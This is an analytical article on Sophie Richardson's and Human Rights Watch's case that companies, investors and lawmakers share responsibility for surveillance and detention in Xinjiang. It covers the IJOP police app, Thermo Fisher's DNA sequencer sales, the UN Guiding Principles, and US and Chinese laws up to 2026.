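# Sophie Richardson on corporate and investor responsibility for AI-enabled repression in China

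## Sophie Richardson, surveillance in Xinjiang and the UN standard for companies

Sophie Richardson is a specialist on human rights in China and co-executive director of Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an advocacy group. From 2006 to 2023 she was China director at Human Rights Watch (HRW), a US-based organisation that investigates abuses around the world. Part of her public work concerns what companies, investors and universities owe to people whom the Chinese police watch and detain with technology that those institutions sold, financed or helped to develop.

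Richardson came to the question from Chinese foreign policy, which she studied around the time of her doctorate and wrote about in a 2009 book on China and Cambodia. After leaving Human Rights Watch, she spent 2024 as a visiting scholar at Stanford University, where she studied how democracies support human rights in China. She has testified before the Canadian and European parliaments and both houses of the US Congress, according to her contributor page on Just Security, a law and policy site.

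Others did most of the technical research behind Richardson's argument. Maya Wang, then HRW's senior China researcher, researched and wrote its main study of police surveillance software. Richardson edited the study, directed HRW's wider China work, and argued before legislatures and in the press about what the findings implied. So the findings about how the surveillance works are HRW's, and much of what Richardson told Congress was HRW's position.

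Most of the evidence comes from Xinjiang, a region in north-western China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim Turkic people live. In 2019 HRW cited credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to one million of them in "political education" camps. In *Atrocities in Xinjiang*, her testimony to two Senate subcommittees, Richardson (2021) said HRW had concluded that the treatment of these groups amounted to crimes against humanity.

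### How a flag becomes a detention

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the Xinjiang police system that pools data on residents and flags people for investigation and possible detention. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, built it. Officials use a phone app to communicate with the system, and HRW obtained a copy of the app in early 2018.

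Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, is based on an analysis of that app. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, used the source code of a November 2017 version to recreate many of the app's screens, which a person who knew the real app recognised. HRW had no username or password and never connected to the police servers. It could see which forms officials fill in and which kinds of alert they receive, but not residents' records, and the central system remained "largely a black box".

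The IJOP collects data from street cameras, from devices that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers, and from checkpoints, some of which read people's phones without their knowledge. It also draws on records of electricity use, parcel deliveries and petrol stations, where drivers must swipe an identity card before filling up. Officials supply the rest, often on home visits. Since 2014 Xinjiang has sent out 200,000 officials to visit and monitor families. The app has fields for a person's height, blood type, car colour and political affiliation, and links all the data to their national identity number.

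The system then looks for departures from what it treats as normal. It raises an alert when the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, when a phone drops off the network, when a household uses too much electricity or when someone stays abroad "too long". It also considers family ties, so a relative's new phone number can trigger an alert. The app prompts officials to record whether a person uses any of 51 network tools that the authorities consider suspicious, including WhatsApp, Viber and virtual private networks, which encrypt and reroute internet traffic. Human Rights Watch also counted 36 types of people the app singles out for data collection, including those who do not "socialize with neighbors".

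Next, the system sends an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. For an electricity alert, the officer visits the household, asks for the reason and picks an answer from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming or no explanation. The officer then marks whether the police should investigate further. When the mission concerns someone back from a long stay abroad, the officer searches the person's phone. The app also scores officials on how well they carry out these tasks.

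The system produces lists of people for officials to evaluate for detention. Official documents state that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Police interrogate the people they pick without giving them access to a lawyer, and send some to the camps. HRW found no sign that prosecutors or courts take part, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve an arrest. Other outcomes are milder. One man told HRW that an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, a week or so after his release from detention, and that the police advised him to stay at home.

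Some of this surveillance uses artificial intelligence. Some cameras recognise faces, and checkpoints can match a face to a name. The app can compare a face with an identity photograph, though separate face-recognition code from the Chinese company Megvii turned out to be inoperable. The authorities also collect voice samples from passport applicants, and Richardson told the Senate that HRW had questioned the speech-recognition company iFlytek about its sale of voice-collection systems to Xinjiang's public security bureau, the regional police authority. Voice recognition seems to have run alongside the IJOP rather than as part of it, since HRW's account of the platform's inputs centres on cameras, phones and checkpoints.

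The flagging looks cruder. Much of it appeared to HRW to consist of simple conditional rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate", though HRW could not tell how far the central system ran anything more advanced. The rest of the system consists of databases, drop-down menus and a very large number of officials. The argument about companies therefore applies to suppliers well beyond AI firms. For example, the app used mapping from Baidu, the Chinese search company, to plan officers' routes.

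### The Aksu list

While the app showed what the police were looking for, a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture gave some idea of whom they detained. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analysed the file, which lists more than 2,000 people whom officials sent to camps between mid-2016 and late 2018, with the reasons. One of them, whom HRW called "Ms. T", is listed because the IJOP flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry records four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length to the second. When HRW called the number, Ms. T's sister answered.

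That call is probably the best single check on the list, which an anonymous source passed to HRW through Radio Free Asia. The other checks were more circumstantial. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as those of close relatives. HRW found accounts on the messaging service WeChat for 14 of the 27 Chinese mobile numbers, and most of the profiles fitted Uyghurs from Aksu. A search of the public database of court verdicts for 20 people with listed crimes found nothing, but the database is far from complete. Two experts on Xinjiang judged the document authentic.

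An official who had worked with the IJOP told HRW in 2019 that localities had arrest quotas, and that officials had detained drunkards, street fighters and people they thought lazy to meet them. Later, he said, officials exhausted by the number of alerts asked leading questions and ticked the harmless answer. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describe a different failure, in which early versions of the IJOP wrongly classed some people as high risk while police had orders to follow the system without question. Both accounts could easily be true, in different places or at different times.

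Richardson's summary was a little stronger than the evidence here. She told the Senate in 2021 that the IJOP "determines who should be rounded up", whereas HRW's research describes a system that selects people and officials who then decide. The difference affects how far the technology is to blame. A supplier could argue that the quotas would have filled the camps anyway. That may be true of the total number detained, but it is a poor answer in a case like Ms. T's, because it is hard to see how the police would have found four phone calls without a system that searched for them.

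### The counter-terrorism justification

The Chinese government presents all this as a response to terrorism, separatism and extremism. It points to violent incidents such as the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. In a March 2019 white paper, it reported the arrest of nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. It defends the camps as vocational training centres meant to stamp out terrorism, according to *Big data turbocharged repression in China's Xinjiang* (2020), a news report in South Africa's Oudtshoorn Courant. Officials also say their predictive systems hit criminals "with precision".

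HRW does not deny that there was violence, but notes that state control of information makes the incidents hard to verify. Some of the app does concern terrorism, since officers must look for violent videos and the families of suicide bombers. But HRW says that most of the behaviour the system monitors has no clear connection to violence or terrorism, and that Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that the definitions can cover an "abnormal" beard.

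The Aksu list supports that answer. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10 percent of the detentions, and accused none of those detainees of committing, plotting or supporting violence. About four in five of them were detained because a relative had downloaded or shared forbidden material, or had been detained on similar grounds.

HRW inferred from the app that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the IJOP. That inference can be challenged because it rests on one version of an app and a list from one part of one prefecture. The objection that the surveillance is disproportionate is harder to answer. International human rights standards require surveillance to be necessary for a legitimate aim, proportionate to it and subject to independent oversight. Tracking everyone's petrol purchases and detaining people over phone calls from a sister would fail that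 test even if the aim were sincere.

### Newer tools

The detailed public evidence on the IJOP dates from 2017 to 2019, and police technology in China has changed since. In 2025 many public security bureaus announced that they had connected their systems to DeepSeek, a Chinese large language model. Ryan and colleagues cite a county bureau in Gansu province that says its version can analyse suspects' movements and vehicle characteristics to help deploy officers. *China*, a survey of AI in criminal justice from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes police in Yunnan province using DeepSeek to forecast where crime will rise and to shift patrols accordingly. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* says police are also exploring using it to write reports.

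An iFlytek executive quoted in The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream* said the company's speech model handles 202 dialects of Chinese and that its software can help police spot people discussing a crime in a roundabout way. Ryan and colleagues found that the state is backing models that monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, which commercial models handle poorly.

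According to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, the Financial Times reviewed more than a dozen procurement documents in 2026 and found that local authorities were adding computer vision and language models to old camera networks to analyse behaviour and predict unrest. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) described a leaked police platform from the city of Zhangjiakou that maps the movements and associates of foreigners. The platform appears to be a demonstration version, but it holds real people's data.

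Much of this evidence consists of what police and vendors say about their own products, so it is better evidence of what they intend than of how well the products work. Ryan and colleagues judged in December 2025 that generative AI was still at a fairly early stage in these surveillance networks, and that its main value probably lay in sorting large amounts of data and steering officials to act quickly. The IJOP was weak at this because it produced more alerts than tired officials could take seriously.

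### The UN Guiding Principles

Foreign suppliers helped build these systems. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) found that US companies had sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance firms. Richardson and HRW rely on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to define what such companies owe the people affected. John Ruggie, a professor who served as the UN Secretary-General's special representative on the subject, drafted the 31 principles, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. The principles are not legally binding, but they set a standard of conduct for businesses of every size. That standard goes beyond compliance with national law, so a company can fall short of it even when a sale is legal.

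The principles' central requirement is human rights due diligence, which is a company's continuing work to find, prevent, reduce and publicly account for harm to people's rights connected with its business. What a company must do about a harm depends on how it is involved in that harm. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), a guide to interpreting the principles, gives examples of each kind of involvement.

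| Relation to the harm | Example | What the company should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causing it | A restaurant routinely discriminates against customers by race | Stop, prevent a repeat and help to remedy the harm |
| Contributing to it | A company gives a government data on internet users, and the government uses it to prosecute dissidents | End its own contribution, use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains, and help to remedy it |
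| Being directly linked to it | A lender finances a business whose project evicts communities, in breach of agreed standards | Use its leverage to stop or reduce the harm; it has no duty to provide a remedy |

Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. A company with too little leverage should try to gain more, for instance by acting with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship (disengagement), after weighing whether leaving would itself hurt people. The more severe the abuse, the less time the company can wait for change. A company that stays must be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm.

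Complicity, or contributing to an abuse that someone else commits, has a narrower meaning in law than in ordinary speech. The standard for aiding and abetting in international criminal law is generally that a company knowingly gave practical help that had a substantial effect on a crime. People may call a company complicit merely for profiting from a crime.

CETC designed and built the IJOP for the police, which on any natural reading is at least a contribution. The position of a company like Thermo Fisher Scientific, the US firm that sold DNA sequencers to Xinjiang's police, is less obvious, and the UN guide has examples that support each side. Its examples of alleged contribution include a firm that builds and maintains a detention camp where inmates suffer inhumane treatment, and its examples of direct linkage include the medical scanner that clinics use to identify female foetuses for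 abortion. An equipment maker will naturally compare itself to the scanner's maker. Much of the disagreement between Richardson and the companies is about whether that comparison still holds once the equipment maker learns that its customer is a police force carrying out mass detention.

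## What companies must check, and when they should leave Xinjiang

How far a supplier shares the blame for its customer's abuses depends partly on what it knew and what it could have found out. In an August 2019 article on foreign firms in Xinjiang, Human Rights Watch set out how a technology company should go about finding out. It listed four steps:

1. Assess the risks to human rights, including the risk that customers use the product for something the company did not intend.
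2. Have independent auditors check the assessment.
3. Publish the names of partners, suppliers and collaborators in the region, including government agencies and laboratories tied to the police.
4. Report publicly on the exercise, to show that the company has applied its policy as well as written one.

Suppose a foreign company is about to sell voice-recognition software to a county public security bureau in Xinjiang, which says it wants to catch telephone fraudsters. The software identifies speakers by comparing recordings with stored samples. The company could do the first step through desk research, which would show that the authorities take voice samples from Turkic Muslims even at police checkpoints, and that much of this biometric data goes into searchable databases. Most of the stored voices would therefore probably belong to people not suspected of fraud, and an honest assessment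 would find a severe risk.

The exercise stalls at the second step because the police hold the information an auditor would need about whose voices the bureau stores, what searches officers have run and what happened to the people they matched. Some of the people the auditor would want to interview may also be in detention. Human Rights Watch conceded that this step would be "exceptionally difficult", since the authorities had balked at giving even UN experts free access to the region.

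The third step is comparatively easy, because the company knows who its customer is. The fourth would require it to announce that it had found a severe risk, failed to check it independently and sold the software anyway. No company would want to publish that, so the fourth step is probably meant mainly to deter such sales.

In this example, the first step alone decides the matter. But HRW gave looser advice in 2019, when it said that firms unable to respect rights in Xinjiang should "reconsider" whether being there was worth the harm and the risk to their reputations.

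### The argument that due diligence is impossible

Two years later Richardson told the Senate that effective human rights due diligence was "not currently possible" for foreign firms that source from Xinjiang. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company must be able to find out, and show publicly, whether its business contributes to abuses.
2. To find out, it needs inspectors who can arrive unannounced and speak to people who do not fear reprisals.
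3. The authorities in Xinjiang allow neither.
4. So companies cannot carry out due diligence there, and they should disengage.

Most of her evidence was about the third premise. At least five firms that audited supply chains in Xinjiang announced in 2020 that they would stop. Some companies had presented quality-control inspectors' findings as adequate, and others had sent inspectors who spoke only Chinese to factories where the workers spoke Uyghur. HRW knew of no company that had carried out a robust assessment of its operations in Xinjiang, let alone published one.

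Richardson also said that since the start of 2021, HRW had privately briefed dozens of banks, investment firms, manufacturers and other businesses at their request. Almost all asked about the ethics of doing business in Xinjiang, and many effectively admitted that they struggled to audit their operations there or anywhere in China. Few were willing to leave. She did not name the companies and acknowledged that they might not be representative. But companies that ask a human rights group for a briefing are presumably more worried than most, so others are, if anything, less willing to leave.

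Later events support the third premise. Irwin and Szadziewski (2025), in *International Hotel Giants Are Profiting Despite Genocide in Xinjiang*, note that Volkswagen and the German chemical company BASF both commissioned or ran audits that found no violations, and that both later decided to leave. German media alleged that employees of a BASF partner firm had spied on Uyghur families and reported "suspicious" behaviour, such as religious belief, to the authorities. A clean audit in Xinjiang is weak evidence that there is no abuse, because workers may be too frightened to describe it. Investigators also face risks. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, a US firm that had been looking into forced labour linked to Xinjiang, and detained five Chinese employees.

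The second premise is easier to dispute, because outsiders have learned a great deal without visiting, as HRW did in its work on the police app. Badger Sportswear, a US maker of athletic clothing, dropped a supplier after learning from the media that forced labour had quite possibly gone into its products. But while such research can show that a supplier took part in abuses, it can hardly ever rule this out, as a company that wants to stay would need to do. The premise therefore still holds in a narrower form, which is that a company cannot clear itself without surprise visits and interviews in which people can speak freely.

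The first premise comes from the UN Guiding Principles, but the UN human rights office seems not to have gone as far as Richardson's conclusion. According to the Australian Human Rights Institute, the office called on businesses in Xinjiang in 2022 to take "all possible measures" to respect human rights, including "enhanced human rights due diligence". That wording suggests some useful checking was still possible. The two positions are compatible only if a company can complete "enhanced" due diligence by concluding that it cannot check and must leave.

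The conclusion also does not follow from the third premise alone. Not knowing whether one is doing harm is different from doing it, and in most places a company that cannot verify a supplier should try harder to do so. The call to leave follows only if the likely harm is very severe. HRW's finding of crimes against humanity supplies that premise, so anyone who rejects the finding can also reject the call to leave.

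### Does the argument apply to companies that sell technology?

Richardson was talking about firms that buy goods from Xinjiang. Most surveillance companies sell products there instead, and the harm comes from how their customers use them. This makes the problem worse in one respect, because a clothing brand can make factory access a condition of its orders, while a software vendor has no comparable leverage over a police force. Nobody can audit a police station in Xinjiang if even a cotton mill there can't be properly audited.

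On the other hand, a company that sells voice recognition to a public security bureau has less need of an audit than a clothing brand, which may not know whether a particular mill uses forced labour. The technology company knows who the buyer is and can read about what that buyer does, so the case for stopping such sales rests on what it already knows. Richardson's argument about impossibility matters more for general-purpose products such as maps, data storage and ordinary cameras, whose use is in doubt.

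Unlike clothing brands, software companies can sometimes also check their own server logs. These mattered in the case of Megvii, the Chinese developer of the face-recognition product Face++. Human Rights Watch's study of the police app, published on 2 May 2019, reported that the app used Face++ to check people's faces against their identity photographs. Megvii had said the day before that it had no relationship with the IJOP, and HRW included the denial. On 27 May, Megvii provided an analysis of its access logs, which indicated that the Face++ account in the app had never been in active use. HRW then independently confirmed that the Face++ code, which was in the log-in function, did not work.

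HRW published a correction in June, which Dai, in *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang*, reported as a retreat from the original claim. The correction mattered to Megvii because the company was planning to list its shares and the US was reportedly considering sanctions against it, according to Biometric Update's *Megvii cleared of supplying biometrics for Chinese surveillance app*. HRW removed Face++ from its recommendations but maintained that they applied to any company providing public security technology in Xinjiang. Megvii also said that it did not design its products to target ethnic groups and that it required clients to avoid infringing human rights, but such a requirement is useful only if the company can find out when a client breaks it.

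The mistake came from treating code as evidence of a relationship. Face++ code in an app shows that a developer put it there, but is weak evidence that Megvii knew or that anyone used it. Human Rights Watch had much better evidence against CETC, the state-owned military contractor, because the buyer's records, the ownership of the firms and the seller's own statements all agreed. The supplier listed in the IJOP's procurement notices was Xinjiang Lianhai Cangzhi, a wholly owned CETC subsidiary. Another company, which CETC fully owned at the time, developed the IJOP app, and both firms' websites listed the app's communication system among their products. In March 2016, CETC had announced that it had won a government contract to build a program that would collate data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism.

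Logs like Megvii's help with due diligence only when the product runs on, or reports to, the vendor's servers, and police can install software on their own servers instead. Even a complete log would record an officer's search for a voice, but not what happened to the speaker.

### Staying and using leverage

The best argument for staying is that a company that leaves gives up whatever leverage it had, and a competitor may take the contract. Richardson recalled that from the 1990s onward, some foreign investors and business associations made a broader version of this argument, insisting that more trade would make the Chinese government less authoritarian. She replied that this had not happened, and that companies had continued to profit while human rights deteriorated, particularly after Xi Jinping took power.

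This verdict on the prediction is fair, though it does not show how the government would have behaved with less trade. It also does not rule out more specific leverage, such as that of a supplier whose product the police need and cannot easily replace. The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region, which included HRW in 2021, addressed that possibility more directly in *Businesses Must Immediately Exit the Uyghur Region* (2024). It argued that companies cannot feasibly use leverage to improve conditions in the region, citing UN guidance that businesses may have "little, if any, leverage" with governments that carry out egregious violations.

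The voice-recognition supplier's situation shows why this is plausible. The company could ask the bureau to search only for fraudsters, but it could not know whether officers complied. It could also threaten to withhold updates and maintenance, which might work for a while if the police had no alternative, but carrying out the threat would amount to leaving.

Richardson still saw some use for leverage, and wanted Congress to press businesses to urge the Chinese authorities "collectively and publicly" to close the camps and dismantle the surveillance. This is slightly at odds with her advice to disengage, because companies that have already left have less to bargain with. The two recommendations are most consistent if companies make the demand jointly and leave if the authorities refuse. Neither she nor the Coalition cited a case where company pressure had changed policing in Xinjiang.

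The evidence that leaving changes anything is not much better. The Coalition said that cutting ties would have "a tangible impact on forced labour". Yet a February 2025 report from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which Irwin and Szadziewski quote, found that all the policies behind the accusations of mass atrocities were continuing and that some were expanding. By then H&M had stopped sourcing cotton from Xinjiang suppliers, and Volkswagen and BASF had announced their withdrawals. A better reason to leave is that the company stops contributing to the abuses, whatever the authorities do next. That reason is strong for a supplier of police software and weaker for companies whose business is less directly connected to the abuses.

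### Import bans and due diligence laws

The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region began with a Call to Action that asked cotton and clothing brands to show that their supply chains were free of abuses or leave Xinjiang. Richardson named seven companies that had agreed to it by June 2021, including Marks & Spencer and ASOS. By February 2024, the Coalition was calling on all companies with operations in Xinjiang to leave immediately, even from joint ventures they did not control.

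Legislation has moved in the same direction, at least for goods. Richardson urged Congress to pass the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which became law in December 2021. It bars imports linked to Xinjiang unless the importer can rule out forced labour. Officials also presume forced labour in anything made, even in part, by companies on a list kept under the Act, unless the importer proves otherwise, according to China Economic Review's *US bans 43 more Chinese companies over forced labor concerns* (2026). This list is separate from the Commerce Department's Entity List. On 31 July 2026 the US added 43 companies to it, bringing the total to 187, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026). It was the largest single addition so far.

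The presumption turns Richardson's reasoning into a rule. If nobody can credibly inspect a factory in Xinjiang, an importer can rarely prove that its goods are free of forced labor, so the goods stay out. But the rule covers only goods that enter the United States. Irwin and Szadziewski found 115 hotels from seven international chains operating in Xinjiang and another 74 in development. The chains mostly license their brands or manage hotels for Chinese owners, so import law hardly affects them. Nor does it cover the sale of voice-recognition software to a police bureau, which is a matter for export controls.

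A general due diligence duty would cover more. Richardson asked Congress for binding requirements on US companies operating in Xinjiang, including rules on how to disengage, but the US still has no general due diligence law. The EU has adopted one, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, though lawmakers have since narrowed it and postponed its start. It also mainly covers suppliers and distributors, and largely excludes what customers do with a product.

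A second EU law, the Forced Labour Regulation, again concerns goods. Starting in December 2027, it will ban products made with forced labour from the EU market. The Commission's guidelines widen the scrutiny of supply chains, according to China Briefing's *EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026). McLoughlin's *How auto supply chains should prepare for EUFLR compliance* (2026) describes the car industry's preparations.

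China's commerce ministry denies that there is forced labour in Xinjiang "in any form" and calls the American listings economic coercion, according to Global Times' *China slams US move to add 40 Chinese firms* (2026). The government could support that denial by giving inspectors free access, but in 2026 it made inspection harder.

### China's new rules on secrecy and supply chains

A regulation on state secrets took effect in Xinjiang on 1 March 2026. It requires government bodies and work units to list their own "work secrets", and party branches to appoint officers who handle reports of leaks, according to Global Voices' *Human rights concerns abound over China’s ‘state secrets’ regulation* (2026). It also promotes using AI to monitor information flows. Human Rights Foundation's *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) adds that officials with access to classified information cannot travel abroad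 for a period after they leave their posts, and in some cases for life. These officials could best tell an auditor how the police use a voice database.

National regulations on supply-chain security followed on 7 April. Article 13 prohibits gathering information about supply chains in China in violation of state rules, and lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) says the article could cover forced-labour audits, supplier questionnaires and site inspections. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* says it creates no new prohibition and only ties such work to existing security and data laws. CMS is still unsure whether the article could apply to routine factory audits. After the Mintz detentions, that uncertainty is probably enough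 to deter many local auditors.

Leaving has become riskier too. Article 15 lets the authorities act against a foreign company that "interrupts normal transactions" with Chinese partners if this causes or may cause substantial harm to supply-chain security. Morgan Lewis thinks a decision to stop supplying Chinese customers could qualify, whatever the company's intent. Cancelling one police contract would not clearly meet that test, but the regulations do not define the key terms.

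China has already used an older blacklist against US companies. It listed the clothing group PVH in February 2025 after investigating its treatment of Xinjiang products, according to Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*. It listed another US company for cutting off supplies of gene-sequencing instruments, according to CMS.

In August the commerce ministry barred everyone in China from dealing with six US organisations that it accused of supporting sanctions over Xinjiang, as Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026) reported. They include the advocacy group Human Rights in China and the Responsible Business Alliance, whose platform handles a substantial share of supplier audits in the country. Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China’s Countermeasure List* (2026) warns that even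 using the alliance's questionnaires without its involvement could be risky.

Richardson limited her 2021 claim to Xinjiang, while the supply-chain rules and the August ban apply throughout China. Companies may therefore find it harder to check factories elsewhere in China that employ workers transferred from Xinjiang. HRW already doubted that anyone had checked these factories properly. The rules also discourage companies from being open about why they leave. Morgan Lewis advises companies that stop supplying Chinese customers to document a commercial reason independent of foreign regulatory pressure. A company that follows this advice can still leave, but it will probably do so without giving the public account that HRW asked for in its fourth step.

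## Lawful sales, public pressure and the limits of US law

Thermo Fisher Scientific, the US company that sold DNA sequencers to police in Xinjiang, said the sales were legal. Human Rights Watch, in *US Firms’ Sales to China’s Police*, did not dispute this but asked whether the sales were defensible. Many other American firms that have supplied the Chinese police give much the same answer as Thermo Fisher.

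### Thermo Fisher in Xinjiang and Tibet

Sequencers, which are not AI, read the DNA in a sample such as blood, and the police store the results in databases they can search for matches. In *Rule by Fear*, her testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Richardson (2019) said that Xinjiang's authorities had taken DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents aged 12 to 65, partly under the guise of a free health programme.

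In June 2017 HRW discovered that Thermo Fisher had sold sequencers to Xinjiang's public security bureau during this campaign. HRW wrote to the company that month and again in August to ask whether it was following the UN Guiding Principles. Thermo Fisher answered that the sales were legal, that it could not monitor the use of everything it made, and that it expected customers to follow "appropriate regulations and industry-standard best practices".

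HRW's accounts differ on how fully Thermo Fisher replied. The article that quotes this defence refers to "replies", but Richardson told the Senate in 2021 that the company had answered the first letter without addressing its questions and had ignored the second. The company may have sent one reply that defended the sales in general terms and skipped the questions about due diligence, but that would not explain the plural "replies".

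Wilbur Ross, then US Commerce Secretary, told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which monitors human rights in the country, that the sales were lawful. The argument about monitoring is weaker. No company can follow every product it makes, but the UN principles let a company that cannot deal with every risk at once start with the most severe, and Thermo Fisher's customer was a police force collecting DNA from a whole population. Expecting the police to follow the rules did not help much either, since China has no privacy protections against state surveillance and no independent courts.

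In February 2019, after questions from members of Congress and a critical New York Times article, Thermo Fisher said it would stop selling human identification technology in Xinjiang. It attributed the decision to "fact-specific assessments". In *Thermo Fisher’s Necessary, But Insufficient, Step in China*, Human Rights Watch asked about sales to police elsewhere in China and how the company would prevent similar sales in future. Richardson linked to that article in her 2019 testimony and told senators it was still unclear whether Thermo Fisher had adopted due diligence policies that might prevent such sales.

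The equipment still reached Xinjiang after the halt. The New York Times found that Chinese companies sold at least $521,165 worth of it to eight police agencies there between May 2019 and June 2021, according to Mind Matters' *U.S.-Made DNA ID Equipment Is Being Sold to Xinjiang’s Police*. Thermo Fisher did not sell to these agencies directly, and the contracts did not name its authorised distributors.

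Yves Moreau, a professor at the University of Leuven in Belgium, had found the contracts on a Chinese bidding website. He described himself as "some professor who doesn't speak Chinese" searching Google in the evening, and said the company should have caught the sales before he did. His discovery undercuts the claim that monitoring was impossible, at least for sales to police. Moreau suggested that Thermo Fisher use contracts to bar its distributors from supplying sanctioned buyers and penalize those that did. But he was unsure how enforceable such contracts would be, and thought the logical course was to stop selling these products in China altogether.

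In December 2022 four members of the Congressional-Executive Commission on China wrote to Thermo Fisher about sales of DNA kits and replacement parts to police in Tibet, according to the commission's *Commissioners Ask Thermo Fisher if Products Involved in Human Rights Abuses* (2022). The members cited an estimate by Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, that police had taken DNA from roughly a quarter to a third of the region's population. They also cited HRW's finding that the collection drives had included children at kindergartens.

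Thermo Fisher replied in January 2023 that it was confident the police were using its products for "police casework and forensics". By the middle of that year it had decided to stop the sales in Tibet, but the decision became public only in January 2024, according to Fortune's *A US biotech company has halted sales of DNA kits in Tibet*. The company attributed the decision to "a number of factors" and said its sales had been consistent with routine forensic work in an area of that size. The Chinese embassy in Washington said the allegation that China collects minorities' DNA for surveillance was groundless.

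Thermo Fisher's statement about the size of its sales could be true, since Tibetan police may have used other suppliers' kits for many of the samples. But routine casework does not explain why police took blood from kindergarten children, so the company had little reason to trust its customer.

Wang and Moreau welcomed the halt but said the problem was national, because police databases may hold more than 140 million DNA profiles, or about 10 percent of China's population. They wanted Thermo Fisher to stop selling these products to all Chinese police, courts and forensic laboratories until it had proper due diligence with independent audits. Both halts followed publicity about one region, and neither affected the same practice elsewhere.

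### The gap in the Tiananmen sanctions

The sales were legal largely because the relevant US rules were old. After Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters in Beijing in 1989, the US restricted exports to China of "equipment or instruments related to crime control and detection". Richardson explained that under these rules an American company could not sell handcuffs to the Chinese police but could sell them a DNA sequencer. The sanctions also covered fingerprinting devices, according to Mind Matters. So lawmakers already understood that tools for identifying people could serve repression, but they listed only the tools in use at the time.

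This history weakens companies' defense that their sales are legal. A company can fairly say that it is not its job to second-guess lawmakers who have considered a product and decided to allow its sale, but nobody made that decision about DNA sequencers in 1990. However, Richardson told senators about the gap in 2019, and the longer Congress leaves it open, the more easily companies can say that lawmakers know about such sales and accept them. Even then, legal permission alone would not satisfy the UN principles.

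In 2019 Richardson asked Congress for new export controls, for more Chinese companies to be added to existing control lists, and for sanctions under the Global Magnitsky Act, which lets the US freeze the assets of people responsible for serious abuses. The government adopted part of this later that year, when it used the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, to block sales to most police agencies in Xinjiang. In 2021 she told senators that HRW supported such listings and sanctions on individuals, and that it also wanted escalating action against Chinese companies.

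She also backed a bill to extend export controls to more technology that governments can use to violate rights. In 2022 the Commerce Department gained the power to control exports for use by foreign "military, security, or intelligence services". But in early 2024 Wang and Moreau were still urging the department to cover DNA identification.

Her proposals for American companies fared worse, except for the forced-labour import law. In 2021 she wanted Congress to question major US companies at a hearing, to press firms, perhaps through legislation, to disclose whom they dealt with in Xinjiang, and to make due diligence compulsory. She was still asking for compulsory due diligence in 2025.

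The Entity List restricts sales to named buyers, so it covers DNA sequencers as well as handcuffs. But a listed buyer can buy through a reseller, and police forces that are not on the list can keep buying. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, argues that export controls have also failed to deal with cloud computing, digital services and the transfer of know-how.

### The Associated Press investigation

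In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP) published Kang's (2025) *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an investigation into US technology in Chinese policing. Kang drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases, thousands of procurement records and more than 100 interviews. He concluded that American companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state and were by far its biggest foreign suppliers.

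Classified blueprints show that in 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the Golden Shield, the main national policing system. In 2019 Dell promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" on its official WeChat account. In 2022 the hard-drive maker Seagate advertised drives "tailor made" for AI video systems that help police control "key persons", the official term for people on police blacklists. Thermo Fisher's website marketed DNA kits to Chinese police as designed for the Chinese population, including Uyghurs and Tibetans, until the AP contacted the company in August 2025. By then the company had stopped selling such products in Xinjiang and Tibet.

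Most of the companies that replied said they followed export controls: IBM, Dell, Cisco, Intel, Thermo Fisher and Amazon Web Services. IBM called any past dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions" and said it had prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. Microsoft said it knew of no evidence that it had knowingly supplied the police or the military during the Golden Shield upgrade. Nvidia said it did not work with Chinese police and had ended its relationships with two surveillance firms it had once promoted. Oracle and Hewlett Packard Enterprise did not comment on the record, and HP and Motorola did not respond.

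Four lawyers told the AP that such sales could go against at least the spirit of US export law at the time. The companies denied this. Raj Bhala, a trade law expert at the University of Kansas, said only that violations were "possible" and that he would need more facts.

The marketing is the most useful evidence for judging responsibility because it shows what the seller expected officers to do with a product, even though it does not show how they used it. A company that advertises to police as a way to control blacklisted people can hardly claim it did not foresee this use. The evidence is much weaker for makers of general-purpose chips and databases, some of which appear in the investigation mainly because their products turned up in police systems.

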